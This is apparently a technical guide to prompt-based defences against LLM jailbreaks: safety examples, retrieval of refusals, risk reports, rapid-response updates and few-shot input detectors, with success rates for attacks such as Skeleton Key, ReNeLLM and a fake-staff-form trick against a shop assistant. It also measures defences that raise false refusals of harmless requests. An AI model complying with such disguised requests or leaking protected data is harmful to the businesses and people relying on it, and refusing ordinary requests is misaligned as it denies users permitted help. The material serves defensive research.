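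Qwen3-8B with reasoning off doesn't fit the pattern. General examples raised its safe rate under the task prompt by 4.7 points on AdvBench and from 84.8% to 93.2% on HarmBench. Refusal examples lowered its AdvBench safe rate under both prompts. For this model, the type of example mattered more than the type of prompt, and the study's advice never to combine examples with a task prompt would have been wrong.

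The study doesn't give false refusal rates for the combinations either. Some of the gains may come from models refusing more requests of all kinds, as several did in the earlier experiments with refusal-only examples.

### The earlier result from SG-Bench

Two years earlier, Mou and colleagues had found that examples could badly damage a role prompt. They ran 8,652 attacks, made from 1,442 harmful requests and six jailbreak templates, on 13 models that have all since been superseded. In their only jailbreak test with examples, they added three everyday instructions and answers, chosen at random from a public training set, to the role prompt. Averaging their results for the ten open models gives these attack success rates:

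| Prompt | Average ASR, ten open models |
|---|---|
| No defence | 26.8% |
| Task prompt | 26.7% |
| Role prompt | 15.5% |
| Role prompt + three general examples | 24.1% |

The task prompt had almost no benefit on average, and the examples cancelled about three quarters of the role prompt's benefit. Adding the examples raised the ASR on all ten open models. On Mistral-7B it rose from 26.4% to 43.0%. Among the three proprietary models, the ASR fell from 6.6% to 5.5% on GPT-4 and from 16.0% to 14.8% on GPT-3.5, and stayed near zero on Claude 3 Haiku.

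*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* tries to reconcile the two sets of results by claiming that the harm in SG-Bench was specific to task prompts. This is a mistake, because Mou and colleagues' jailbreak test combined examples only with the role prompt. The studies' results conflict, since adding general examples to a role prompt lowered Llama-2-7B's safe rate on the SG-Bench requests by 6.5 points in the 2024 test but didn't change it in the 2026 test. The studies used different examples and judges, and either difference could explain the gap.

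The random choice of examples may explain part of the damage. Mou and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether a response was safe. For this task they wrote three relevant examples by hand, and error rates fell on 10 of the 13 models. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the result fits the suspicion that examples unrelated to the developer's purpose mostly distract the model.

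### Role reinforcement and diluted attention

The 2026 study proposes that role prompts benefit from examples because the examples reinforce them. This is close to the mixture theory behind In-Context Defense. On that theory, the role prompt sets the starting odds in favour of safe behaviour, and each example improves them.

Task prompts supposedly suffer because the examples dilute the model's attention. Each time the model produces a token, it distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens before it, so a longer prompt can leave less for the instruction. If the instruction has length *L*₀ and the examples have total length *L*_F, the study argues that the instruction's expected share shrinks roughly in line with

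*L*₀ / (*L*₀ + *L*_F).

This formula does not distinguish a task from a role. With three examples of about 25 words each, the 22-word role prompt makes up 23% of the combined text and the 26-word task prompt makes up 26%. The formula therefore predicts slightly more dilution for the role prompt, which is the opposite of the observed effect.

The study adds that a role prompt benefits from being at the start of the context, while examples push a task instruction towards the middle, where models tend to overlook things. But it defines a defended prompt, for both types of system prompt, as the system prompt followed by the examples and then the user's request. It also attributes the greater harm from refusal examples to their length, although the one refusal example it prints is shorter than the general one.

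The length of a piece of text doesn't determine how much attention a model gives it, because the model can learn to give irrelevant text very little. The study describes its mechanisms as hypotheses and states that it didn't measure attention.

An experiment to test the reinforcement explanation would have to vary the number of examples, which was always three in the study. If the explanation is right, the safe rate should rise with each added example. The experiment would also need a role unrelated to safety, such as "You are an assistant for a bicycle shop", because examples that work by reinforcing a safe role should help less there. Running the examples with no system prompt would show whether they need a role to reinforce.

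Dilution is easier to test. Researchers could replace the examples with irrelevant text of the same length and see whether the safe rate falls by as much. They could also move the instruction after the examples and see whether the safe rate recovers. Then they should measure how much attention the model gives to the instruction. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) does something similar for ordinary instruction-following. It compares the attention that models give to the constraints in an instruction with and without written reasoning, and reports a larger average drop in the cases where reasoning made the answer worse. Such measurements only show a correlation, so the stronger test would be to increase the attention on the instruction artificially and check whether the refusals return.

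Both experiments would need several wordings of each prompt. With only one wording of each, a researcher could mistake an effect of the phrasing for an effect of the kind of instruction.

### Examples and reasoning models

When Qwen3-8B was set to write out its reasoning before answering, adding examples lowered its safe rate on AdvBench by 4.9 to 15.9 points across all four combinations of example type and system prompt. Refusal examples lowered it most, from 90.8% to 77.6% under the role prompt and from 77.4% to 61.5% under the task prompt. General examples under the role prompt also lowered the safe rate on each of the other three benchmarks. The comparison with reasoning off is a good one because the model's weights are identical, but it covers only one small model.

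The study suggests that each step of reasoning gives an attack another chance to persuade the model. If so, reasoning should make models less safe even without examples, but the evidence on that is mixed. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that switching reasoning on raised the rate of harmful answers in three sizes of Qwen3, from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version. *SafeRBench* (2025) finds that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest less safe. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), jailbreaks succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.1 34.4% of the time with reasoning off and 25.0% with it on, though the test had only 96 jailbreak prompts.

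Another possibility is that examples interfere with reasoning models generally, including on tasks unrelated to safety. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) reports that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became steadily less accurate on hard science questions as the number of examples grew. Bare question-and-answer pairs, the format of the printed safety examples in the 2026 jailbreak study, did the most harm. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) finds that a single example helped most of the R1 models it tested on competition mathematics, but further examples rarely helped and often hurt. Larger models can be affected too. In *Absurd World* (2026), the full DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy on a set of altered reasoning problems fell from 100% to between 88% and 98% when the prompt included examples.

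None of these three is a safety test, but together they make general interference a plausible explanation. If it is right, two changes that are easy to test might reduce the damage: using one safety example instead of three, and writing an example that includes some reasoning rather than a bare refusal.

Instructions without examples have a better record on reasoning models. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2025) added a one-line request for a safe answer to each attack prompt and tested models with reasoning switched on. Against AutoDAN, an algorithm that evolves readable jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 70.8% to 1.7% on DeepSeek's hosted model and from 30.0% to 0.8% on ByteDance's Doubao. On the small open model Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 40.2% to 21.5%. Yang tested the hosted models with attacks that had already worked on open models, and did not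 adapt those attacks to the added line.

An instruction can also make a model less accurate on harmless tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningGuard*, applied the self-reminder from 2023 to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over six tests, the rate of harmful final answers fell from 46.4% to 19.7% on the Qwen-based model and from 41.8% to 29.8% on the Llama-based one. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems also fell, from 92.9% to 74.5% and from 85.5% to 71.8% respectively.

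For a reasoning model, then, it makes sense to start with an instruction alone and add examples only if a test shows that they help. No such test is known for the flagship models of autumn 2026, though one may exist. The 2026 jailbreak study did not cover GPT-4 or Claude for lack of access, and its largest models are far smaller than those behind most commercial products.

### Running a four-way comparison

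A developer can run the comparison on their own model in five steps:

1. Fix the model version, its settings and whether reasoning is on. Write the instruction and the examples, and keep the examples out of the test set.
2. Collect a few hundred attacks and a few hundred legitimate requests, preferably ones that resemble the product's real traffic.
3. Run every request under four prompts: no defence, the instruction only, the examples only, and both. If the replies vary between runs, repeat each request several times.
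4. Score all the replies with the same judge, without telling it which prompt produced them, and check a sample by hand.
5. Compare the four safe rates and the four false refusal rates.

Relying on a single judge matters because the attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on which model does the scoring. When Mou and colleagues had four models score the same replies from GPT-3.5, the ASR ranged from 14.9% to 38.7%. The judges still agreed on the ranking of the six models they scored, so comparisons within one judge's scores are more reliable than comparisons between judges.

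With a reasoning model, the judge should score the reasoning and the final answer separately, as Wang and colleagues do. Searching for refusal phrases works especially badly for these models. Yang found that about 80% of harmful responses contained at least one phrase from a standard refusal list, often because the model noted that the request was illegal before answering it anyway.

Suppose the bicycle shop runs 600 attacks and 400 legitimate requests and gets these results, which are invented:

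| Prompt | Safe rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70% | 1% |
| Instruction only | 90% | 2% |
| Examples only | 84% | 5% |
| Both | 92% | 6% |

The examples add 14 points on their own but only 2 on top of the instruction. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the interaction between them:

(both − instruction only) − (examples only − no defence) = (92 − 90) − (84 − 70) = −12 points.

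A negative interaction here means that the instruction and the examples mostly stop the same attacks, not that the examples do harm. The 2026 study uses "interaction effect" for the first bracket alone, and it couldn't calculate the second because it had no examples-only condition. The first bracket is more useful for deployment because it measures what the examples add to the prompt the shop would otherwise use.

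The shop still has to decide whether 2 points is more than chance. Because both prompts faced the same attacks, only the attacks on which they disagree matter. Say that the combined prompt stops *b* = 30 attacks that the instruction alone lets through, and lets through *c* = 18 that the instruction alone stops. With *n* = 600 attacks, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 2 points, and its standard error is approximately

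√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(48 − 0.24) / 600 ≈ 1.15 points.

A 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.3 to +4.3 points, which includes zero. False refusals tripled from 8 to 24 in 400. Based on these figures, the shop should leave the examples out, or rewrite them and run the test again.

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent. If the shop makes its 600 attacks by putting 100 requests into six templates, the uncertainty is probably larger, and the shop should calculate the interval by resampling whole requests instead of single attacks. If the examples appear to do harm, two more conditions are worth testing. One replaces the examples with neutral text of the same length, to check whether length is the problem. The other rewrites the instruction from a task to a role, or from a role to a task.

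## Selecting examples for each request and adding new ones after an attack

A fixed list of safety examples can fail badly against an attack that looks nothing like them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* using Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that asks the model to attach a warning to forbidden answers instead of refusing. Skeleton Key succeeded 53.4% of the time on average against three undefended open models. In-Context Defense (ICD), which uses a fixed list of refusals, lowered this only to about 41%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. The roughly five extra successes in a hundred attacks could be chance, but the examples clearly didn't help.

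They also tried ICD with examples of the model refusing requests disguised by a different jailbreak, ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside a task such as completing a table or a piece of code. With these examples, Skeleton Key's average ASR was 42.5%, so showing the model refusals of ReNeLLM requests did little to defend it against Skeleton Key.

Chen, Wei and colleagues propose Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), a defence that stores many safety examples and shows the model only the few that most resemble the incoming request.

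### How SCR works

1. The developer fills a store with harmful requests and refusals. Chen, Wei and colleagues took 50,000 pairs from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. These requests are plain, with no jailbreak around them.
2. An embedding model converts each stored request into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a message arrives, the same model converts it too, and the system compares the result with every vector in the store. A common measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point the same way.
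4. The system puts the closest examples, usually four, into the prompt ahead of the user's message.
5. When somebody identifies a new attack, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests, pairs each disguised request with a refusal, and adds the pairs to the store.

The refusals in step 5 come from giving a safe model the undisguised request, much as in ICD. No model needs retraining, and one store can serve several models. But the developer has to understand the new attack well enough to reproduce it on other requests.

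Besides examples, SCR's prompt contains a short instruction to answer safely and ethically. The study does not test that instruction alone, so the nearest substitute is its results for the self-reminder, a different safety instruction.

### Finding the right examples and using them

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested retrieval by adding a few examples of one attack to stores of between 500 and 50,000 others, then checking whether the four retrieved examples belonged to that attack. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, accuracy approached 100% once the store held 8 to 16 examples of the attack. Accuracy was lower for a third attack, which translates the request into Marathi. The researchers attribute this to multilingual requests already in the store, which could be retrieved instead.

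The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all since superseded. These are the average ASRs:

| Attack | Examples of this attack in the store | No defence | Self-reminder | ICD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | 100 | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Translation | 100 | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Transferred suffixes | None added | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
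| 50 harmful examples | None added | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | None added | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP, a branching relative of PAIR | None added | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |

SCR had the lowest average in every row. Its zero for translation is only a small improvement over ICD, which had already stopped nearly all of those attacks. In the bottom four rows, the store contained only its original plain requests, so SCR could match the subject of an attack but not its disguise. It still beat ICD by 6 to 13 points, though some of that gap may come from SCR's added instruction.

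With SCR in place, Skeleton Key still succeeded in 32.6% of attempts on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 10.2% on Llama, a failure that isn't visible in the averages. Retrieval was almost perfect for this attack, so missing the right examples can't have been the problem. Qwen received four example refusals of the same trick and still complied about a third of the time. Adding more Skeleton Key examples to the store would probably not change that.

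The number of retrieved examples made little difference. Across Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the average ASR was 18.5% with two examples, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. The gap between two and four is about 13 attacks in 600. On Qwen, Skeleton Key's ASR was 34.7% with two examples, 43.9% with three, which is slightly worse than no defence, and 32.6% with four. ReNeLLM's average ASR with four examples is 12.0% in this comparison but 9.7% in the main results, and the difference is unexplained.

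### What SCR costs

In tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the method raised inference time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, or by about two thirds. Retrieval accounts for 13.3 seconds of the increase and the longer prompts for the other 19.2. The retrieval model also took up 29.0 GB of graphics memory, nearly as much as the 30.3 GB used by the answering model. These measurements don't support the researchers' description of the overhead as "negligible" when they introduce the method. Elsewhere they call it "manageable" and list it as a limitation for services with very heavy traffic.

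A developer could probably reduce the overhead by using a smaller embedding model, though somebody would need to check that it still finds the right examples. The current embedding model has 7 billion parameters, about as many as the models it protects, and would take up a much smaller share of a system built around a large model.

The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge. Scores on programming, mathematics and general knowledge changed little on average, although Llama's programming score fell from 61.6% to 57.3% and Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. But few of these questions resemble a harmful request. A customer at the bicycle shop who asks how to redeem a voucher code is a harder case, because SCR will retrieve the four most similar requests from its store of examples, and all four will be paired with refusals. Better retrieval will make those refused requests more similar to the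 customer's legitimate question.

Refusal-only examples caused many false refusals in some of the earlier experiments, so this needs testing. The shop could try storing answered requests alongside refused ones, or skipping the examples when no stored request is very similar to the message.

### Before the first report

The tests of Skeleton Key, ReNeLLM and translation all begin after the developer has discovered the attack and stored 100 examples of it. The test attacks used the same methods as the stored examples. This fairly simulates the days after an update, but real attackers also use jailbreaks before anyone reports them.

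The missing experiment is a test of SCR against Skeleton Key with only the original 50,000 requests in the store. The closest evidence is mixed. ICD's 41% suggests that unrelated refusals do little against this attack, but the results on PAIR and TAP suggest that refusals on the same subject help somewhat even when the disguise is new. Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that SCR may struggle with highly novel attacks that the store doesn't represent.

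An attacker who knows about the store could also try to make the system select the wrong examples. The embedding reflects the whole message, so changing the text around a harmful request can change which examples the system selects. Chen, Wei and colleagues report no attack designed to do this, so retrieval may be much less accurate against such attackers than their results suggest.

### Generating a risk report instead

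A defence can avoid depending on stored attacks by analysing each request afresh. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to screen requests before they reach the answering model. The screening model either blocks the request or writes a short report on the request's risks. The system places this report before the user's message, in place of the safety examples.

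The system has two versions. In the lighter one, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B labels the request safe, unsafe or controversial in a single pass. The system refuses unsafe requests. For the rest, it passes on the label and any risk categories in a report of about 28 tokens. The heavier version uses an agent that can extract names and relationships, search for known jailbreak patterns and call other classifiers before it reaches a verdict. Its reports averaged about 186 tokens with gpt-oss-20b as the analyst and 303 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

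The table gives results for the final answers of Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, on requests from AdvBench. The number in brackets is the average harmfulness score from a judge model, on a scale from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request).

| Attack | No defence | One pass | Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False appeals to cited authority (DarkCite) | 82% (1.00) | 20% (1.01) | 7% (1.00) | 25% (1.00) |
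| Disguised request that the model reconstructs (DRA) | 98% (3.18) | 67% (2.33) | 1% (1.00) | 15% (1.07) |
| Story, single turn | 75% (2.04) | 46% (1.23) | 7% (1.04) | 26% (1.05) |
| Story, several turns | 100% (2.26) | 69% (1.34) | 54% (1.39) | 50% (1.04) |
| Automated attack on the model's reasoning (AutoRAN) | 88% (2.77) | 70% (1.30) | 54% (1.05) | 27% (1.04) |

In the first row, Xu and colleagues count 82% of the DarkCite attacks on the undefended model as successful, even though the model's average harmfulness score was the lowest possible. They count an attack as successful whenever the response lacks certain phrases of refusal or redirection. For this attack, the fall from 82% to 20% mostly reflects a change in wording, because there was almost no harm to prevent.

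The harmfulness scores are a better guide, and the agent still does better on them. For the disguised requests, the agent lowered the score from 3.18 to almost 1, while the single-pass version lowered it only to 2.33. In one of the paper's examples, the guard in the single-pass version labelled a request for help with identity theft, presented as educational, as safe, and the answering model then praised the request as ethically sound. A mistaken report may be worse than none if the answering model trusts it, although Xu and colleagues don't test this.

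Safety Context Injection has the advantage of not needing a report of an earlier attack, but the results don't show that adding a risk report works better than using the same analyst as a simple filter. A blocked request automatically receives the safest score, and the study doesn't compare the full method with blocking alone. The tests also contain only attacks, so they don't measure how often the method refuses harmless requests.

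### Learning from a few observed attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some attacks will get through, so they propose watching for new jailbreaks and updating the safeguards quickly once one appears. They tested six attack strategies, including Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, against GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which newer models have since replaced. A guard model checked each request before it reached the answering model.

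A language model first turned each observed attack into many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests, a step that Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. They generated 1,000 variants per strategy and used them to update the defence in five different ways:

| Method | Use of the observed attacks and variants | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Write search patterns that match them | Cut the ASR more than 15-fold after one example, but did much worse on altered attacks |
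| Fine-tuned guard | Train the guard on them, with ordinary requests | Largest reduction on both original and altered attacks |
| Embedding classifier | Train a small classifier on their vectors | Did much worse on altered attacks |
| Few-shot guard | Show the guard the five most similar | Held up better on altered attacks than patterns or the embedding classifier |
| Defensive suffix | Find text that neutralises a similar attack and add it to the request | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on the originals |

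The few-shot guard is the closest to SCR. Both select attacks similar to the request from a store, but SCR shows them to the model that answers the user, while the few-shot guard uses them to decide whether to let the request through. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also retrieves known attacks for a detector, and can adapt to new attacks without training.

With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the ASR by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on altered versions. These reductions are relative, so if an attack originally succeeded half the time, a 93.6% reduction would leave an ASR of 3.2%.

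"One example" also needs some qualification, since the guard trained on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, nearly all of them generated variants. Training on these variants cut its average ASR across both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%. Generating variants should be easy to add to SCR, whose step for new attacks already produces something similar.

All five methods increased refusals of ordinary requests, though the fine-tuned guard did so only slightly. Peng and colleagues took these requests from a version of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, that had already been filtered for inappropriate content. Like the harmless prompts in earlier tests, they include few of the borderline cases that cause most trouble.

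Rapid Response fine-tunes only the guard and leaves the answering model unchanged. Chen, Wei and colleagues misdescribe this design when they argue that repeatedly fine-tuning language models makes it expensive and might make a model forget other skills. They also claim that SCR is more robust because it covers both familiar and new attacks, but they don't test the two methods side by side.

According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic's production safeguards include the Rapid Response framework. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that adjustments to its classifiers can often be made in 1 to 10 days, while an attack that exposes a more fundamental weakness can take weeks or months to address. No published tests of SCR, Safety Context Injection or the five methods above on the flagship models of autumn 2026 were found.

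### One update, from report to retest

Suppose the bicycle shop runs SCR, and on a Monday its staff notice strangers using the staff discount code. They find in the chat logs that several customers got the code by asking the assistant to fill in a made-up staff form. The figures in this example are invented.

A large developer has more ways to learn of an attack than the shop, which has only its logs and staff. Anthropic describes slower, more powerful classifiers that review past conversations, payments of $1,500 to $26,000 to outsiders who report broad jailbreaks, and contractors who monitor forums and black markets.

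1. **Contain and confirm.** The shop cancels the code and replays the logged message ten times. The attack succeeds seven times. How urgently to act is a matter of judgement, since, as Anthropic pointed out in 2026, there is no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak.

2. **Generate variants.** A language model writes versions that use the same trick to request other protected information, such as supplier prices. Staff discard any that have lost the trick, a frequent problem with the variants that Peng and colleagues generated. They put 20 in the new set of examples and keep 40 for testing. Somebody who hasn't seen these writes 30 looser variants, because the first version reported may not be the strongest. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes government testers who automatically refined a weaker jailbreak into one that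 worked across many requests.

3. **Write and check the examples.** Staff collect a refusal for each of the 20 by asking for the same information without the disguise. They remove near-duplicates so that one attack doesn't crowd out the rest of the store. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which stores written rules instead of examples, does this automatically and allows at most four rules per type of attack. A person should also read anything that comes from outside, because *Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can corrupt an update through the attacks they submit.

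4. **Keep the new examples out of live use.** The shop tests them in a copy of the store. *From static to adaptive* (2025) takes a similar precaution in a detector, holding new samples in a short-term memory that retrieval can't reach.

5. **Retest.** The shop runs the original message, both sets of variants, its older attacks and a set of ordinary requests about forms. *AgentAntibody* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, builds a smaller version of this check into every update: the new record must recognise the attack that prompted it, and a correction for a false alarm must let the harmless case through.

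The first update fixes the reported attack but causes a new problem:

| Test | Before | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported message, 10 runs: successes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 similar variants: successes | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 looser variants: successes | 18 | 12 | 5 |
| 300 older attacks: successes | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 200 ordinary requests about forms: refusals | 2 | 14 | 3 |

If the shop had tested only the reported message, it would have released the first update. That update would have refused 7% of ordinary requests about forms and still let through 12 of the 30 looser variants.

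The retrieval log shows that in ten of those 12 cases the system retrieved none of the new examples, so the example store needs a wider range of wordings. In the other two, it retrieved them and the model complied anyway, as Qwen did under Skeleton Key. More examples are unlikely to help there, so the shop needs a different safeguard, such as keeping the code out of anything the assistant can read.

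For the second update, staff add 15 refusals with looser wording and 20 ordinary form requests with helpful answers. The results improve, but the shop used the looser variants to decide what to change, so it should write a fresh set of variants before relying on the figure of 5 in 30.

The whole process might take two days. If customers had been sharing the trick for twelve days before anybody noticed, a faster update could shorten only the last two days of exposure. Peng and colleagues say that Rapid Response works best when each failure does little damage and there is time to fix the weakness before the damage mounts up. For example, the shop can replace a leaked discount code but can't undo the leak of a customer's home address.

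## Using examples to build an input detector

Labelled examples can also go into the prompt of a detector, which checks each message before the answering model receives it.

The detector can be the answering model itself, called with a different prompt. Models often recognise attacks that they would otherwise obey, although a message could still fool a model in both roles. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested fifteen models on web pages containing prompt injections, both as agents carrying out a task and as detectors. As detectors, the models flagged 74% of the pages whose injections they followed as agents. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2.0%. The 74% somewhat overstates the models' ability to detect attacks, because a few of the weaker models also flagged more than half of the clean pages.

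### What the detector receives

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the fullest public instructions for setting up such a detector. The name covers two open-weight models that OpenAI trained to classify text by whatever written policy a developer supplies. The policy goes in the system message and the text to classify goes in the user message. OpenAI recommends a policy with four parts, which the bicycle shop could fill in like this:

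- **Instructions:** return 1 if the message is manipulated and 0 if it is ordinary, and nothing else.
- **Definitions:** "staff-only information" means the staff discount code, supplier prices and other customers' details.
- **Criteria:** claiming a job title to get staff-only information counts as manipulation, but asking how a discount works doesn't.
- **Examples:** four to six short messages, each labelled 0 or 1.

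The guide advises against words like "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Based on early testing, it recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the models can handle about 10,000. The fastest output is a single 0 or 1. According to OpenAI, asking for a short reason and the rule number makes the model reason more carefully. The longer output also shows the shop's staff which rule needs rewriting.

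### Choosing examples near the boundary

OpenAI recommends examples close to the line between the two labels, with some on each side. Pairs of similar requests are a natural way to do this, as they are for the answering model's examples. The shop could pair a request from a customer who says he works at head office and wants the staff code with one from a customer who asks whether her sister at head office can use a staff discount online. The two requests share a subject and much of their vocabulary, and differ only in purpose.

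Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) built 100 pairs on this principle for their experiments in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. Both requests in a pair use the same verb. For example, one asks about disposing of evidence after a crime and the other about disposing of recyclable materials. The requests are also closely matched in length, so a model can't separate the two groups by format.

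Surface cues can mislead detectors. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found that existing filters rejected harmless text because it resembled harmful text. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), two detectors retrained on injections flagged 39% to 47% of harmless Wikipedia text, apparently because they had learned to recognise the kind of text around the injections. Six examples in a prompt can't teach an association as strongly as thousands in training, but they could mislead a model in the same way if every manipulated example shares a topic.

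### Instructions inside the text being checked

A detector has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can use that text to try to influence the classification, for example by claiming that somebody has already approved the message or by including a fake label. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the policy in the system message, putting the incoming text between markers, and telling the detector that everything between them is material to classify, though the detector may still follow instructions in the text.

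OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the system message forbade a certain phrase and a user message tried to make the model produce it. The larger safeguard model resisted 80.7% of the time and the smaller one 64.2%, compared with 91.2% and 79.3% for the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made them. OpenAI could not explain the drop. It ran the test in ordinary chat, for which the safeguard models aren't intended, so the figures don't measure how often an attacker could change a label. But making a detector output "0" is a similar trick, so the shop should include messages that attempt it in its tests.

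The application also needs a rule for replies that contain no valid label. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages in BrowseSafe++. Counting each refusal as a flag gave it a false positive rate of 23.6% on pages in HTML, compared with 6.5% on the pages it did classify. Treating a missing label as "ordinary" would avoid those false alarms, but anyone who could provoke a refusal would get past the detector. The safer default is to hold the message and ask the model again.

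### Better separation or a lower threshold

If adding examples makes a detector catch more attacks, it may have become better at telling attacks from ordinary messages, or just more likely to flag any message.

Suppose the detector gives every message a suspicion score and flags those above 1.5. The scores follow a normal distribution with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Ordinary messages average 0 and manipulated ones average 1.5. Half of the manipulated messages then score above the threshold, along with 6.7% of the ordinary ones. Examples could change this in two ways:

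| Effect of the examples | Manipulated messages flagged | Ordinary messages flagged | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 50% | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Only manipulated scores rise, to an average of 2.5 | 84% | 6.7% | 2.5 |

If every score rises by 0.5, the developer has gained nothing that lowering the threshold to 1.0 wouldn't have achieved without examples. Separation is the distance between the two averages, and a developer can estimate it from the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

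separation = *z*(TPR) − *z*(FPR)

Here *z*(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution falls. When every score rises by 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5, as before. Real detectors' scores won't follow the normal curve exactly, so small differences in separation mean little.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a Llama model as a detector under four wordings of the same prompt, without examples. The model's detection rate ranged from 11% of prompt injections, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives. Much of that gap comes from a lower threshold, but the separation given by the formula also rises from about 1.0 to 2.4. If only the threshold had moved, the detector would have caught about 54% of the injections at the higher false positive rate. Wording alone can therefore improve a detector, so a test of whether examples help has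 to keep the wording fixed.

Adjusting a detector's threshold can improve it without changing its underlying score. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) applied a harmfulness score from inside a model to languages with little training data. The threshold carried over from better-covered languages often fitted badly, and resetting it with one or two harmful and harmless examples per language often improved classification.

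The shop can test the effect of its examples by running the detector with and without them on the same labelled messages. In an invented case, adding the examples raises the true positive rate from 70% to 85% and the false positive rate from 4% to 10%. The separation is 2.3 both times, so the examples have made the detector flag more messages without making it better at telling harmful from harmless ones. A further run with the examples' labels shuffled would show whether those labels matter, which is worth checking because earlier work found that the format of examples can matter more than their labels.

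### What a safety prompt changes inside a model

Zheng and colleagues looked for the same distinction in the internal states of eight open 7-billion-parameter chat models, all since superseded. They considered two explanations for why a written safety instruction makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. The instruction might help the model recognise harm, or the model might already recognise it and the instruction might only make it more likely to refuse.

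They ran their paired requests without an instruction and with each of three instructions. For each request, they recorded the model's internal state at the last token, then reduced these states to two dimensions and plotted them. Even without an instruction, a straight line separated most harmful requests from harmless ones. The instructions moved both groups in a similar direction, towards the region where the models refuse, without noticeably widening the gap between them. The movement was clearest for harmful requests.

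The models' answers are consistent with this. The table shows the effect of Llama-2's official safety prompt on three of the models, based on 20 responses to each request:

| Model | Harmful requests obeyed, without → with | Harmless requests refused, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| CodeLlama | 4% → 1% | 6% → 20% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 27% → 0% | 0% → 2% |

If refusals count as flags, the separation stays at about 3.1 for Vicuna and goes from 3.3 to 3.2 for CodeLlama, so the prompt did little on these two models except lower the threshold. The formula doesn't work for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so it gives no figure for Mistral, but that model's results show that lowering the threshold can be worthwhile. If a model already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests well, a push towards refusal stops many harmful requests while blocking few harmless ones.

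Zheng and colleagues judged the gap from plots, and their requests contained no jailbreak wording. They also tested instructions given to models that answer requests, not examples given to a detector. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a detector has learned anything from its examples just because it flags more inputs.

They then tried to improve the separation directly. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), treats the safety prompt as a set of adjustable numbers instead of words. Let *c* be the change in the model's refusal score for one request when the tuned prompt replaces the original, and let σ(*c*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*c*)). The main part of the training penalty is

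−log σ(*c*) for a harmful request, and −log(1 − σ(*c*)) for a harmless one.

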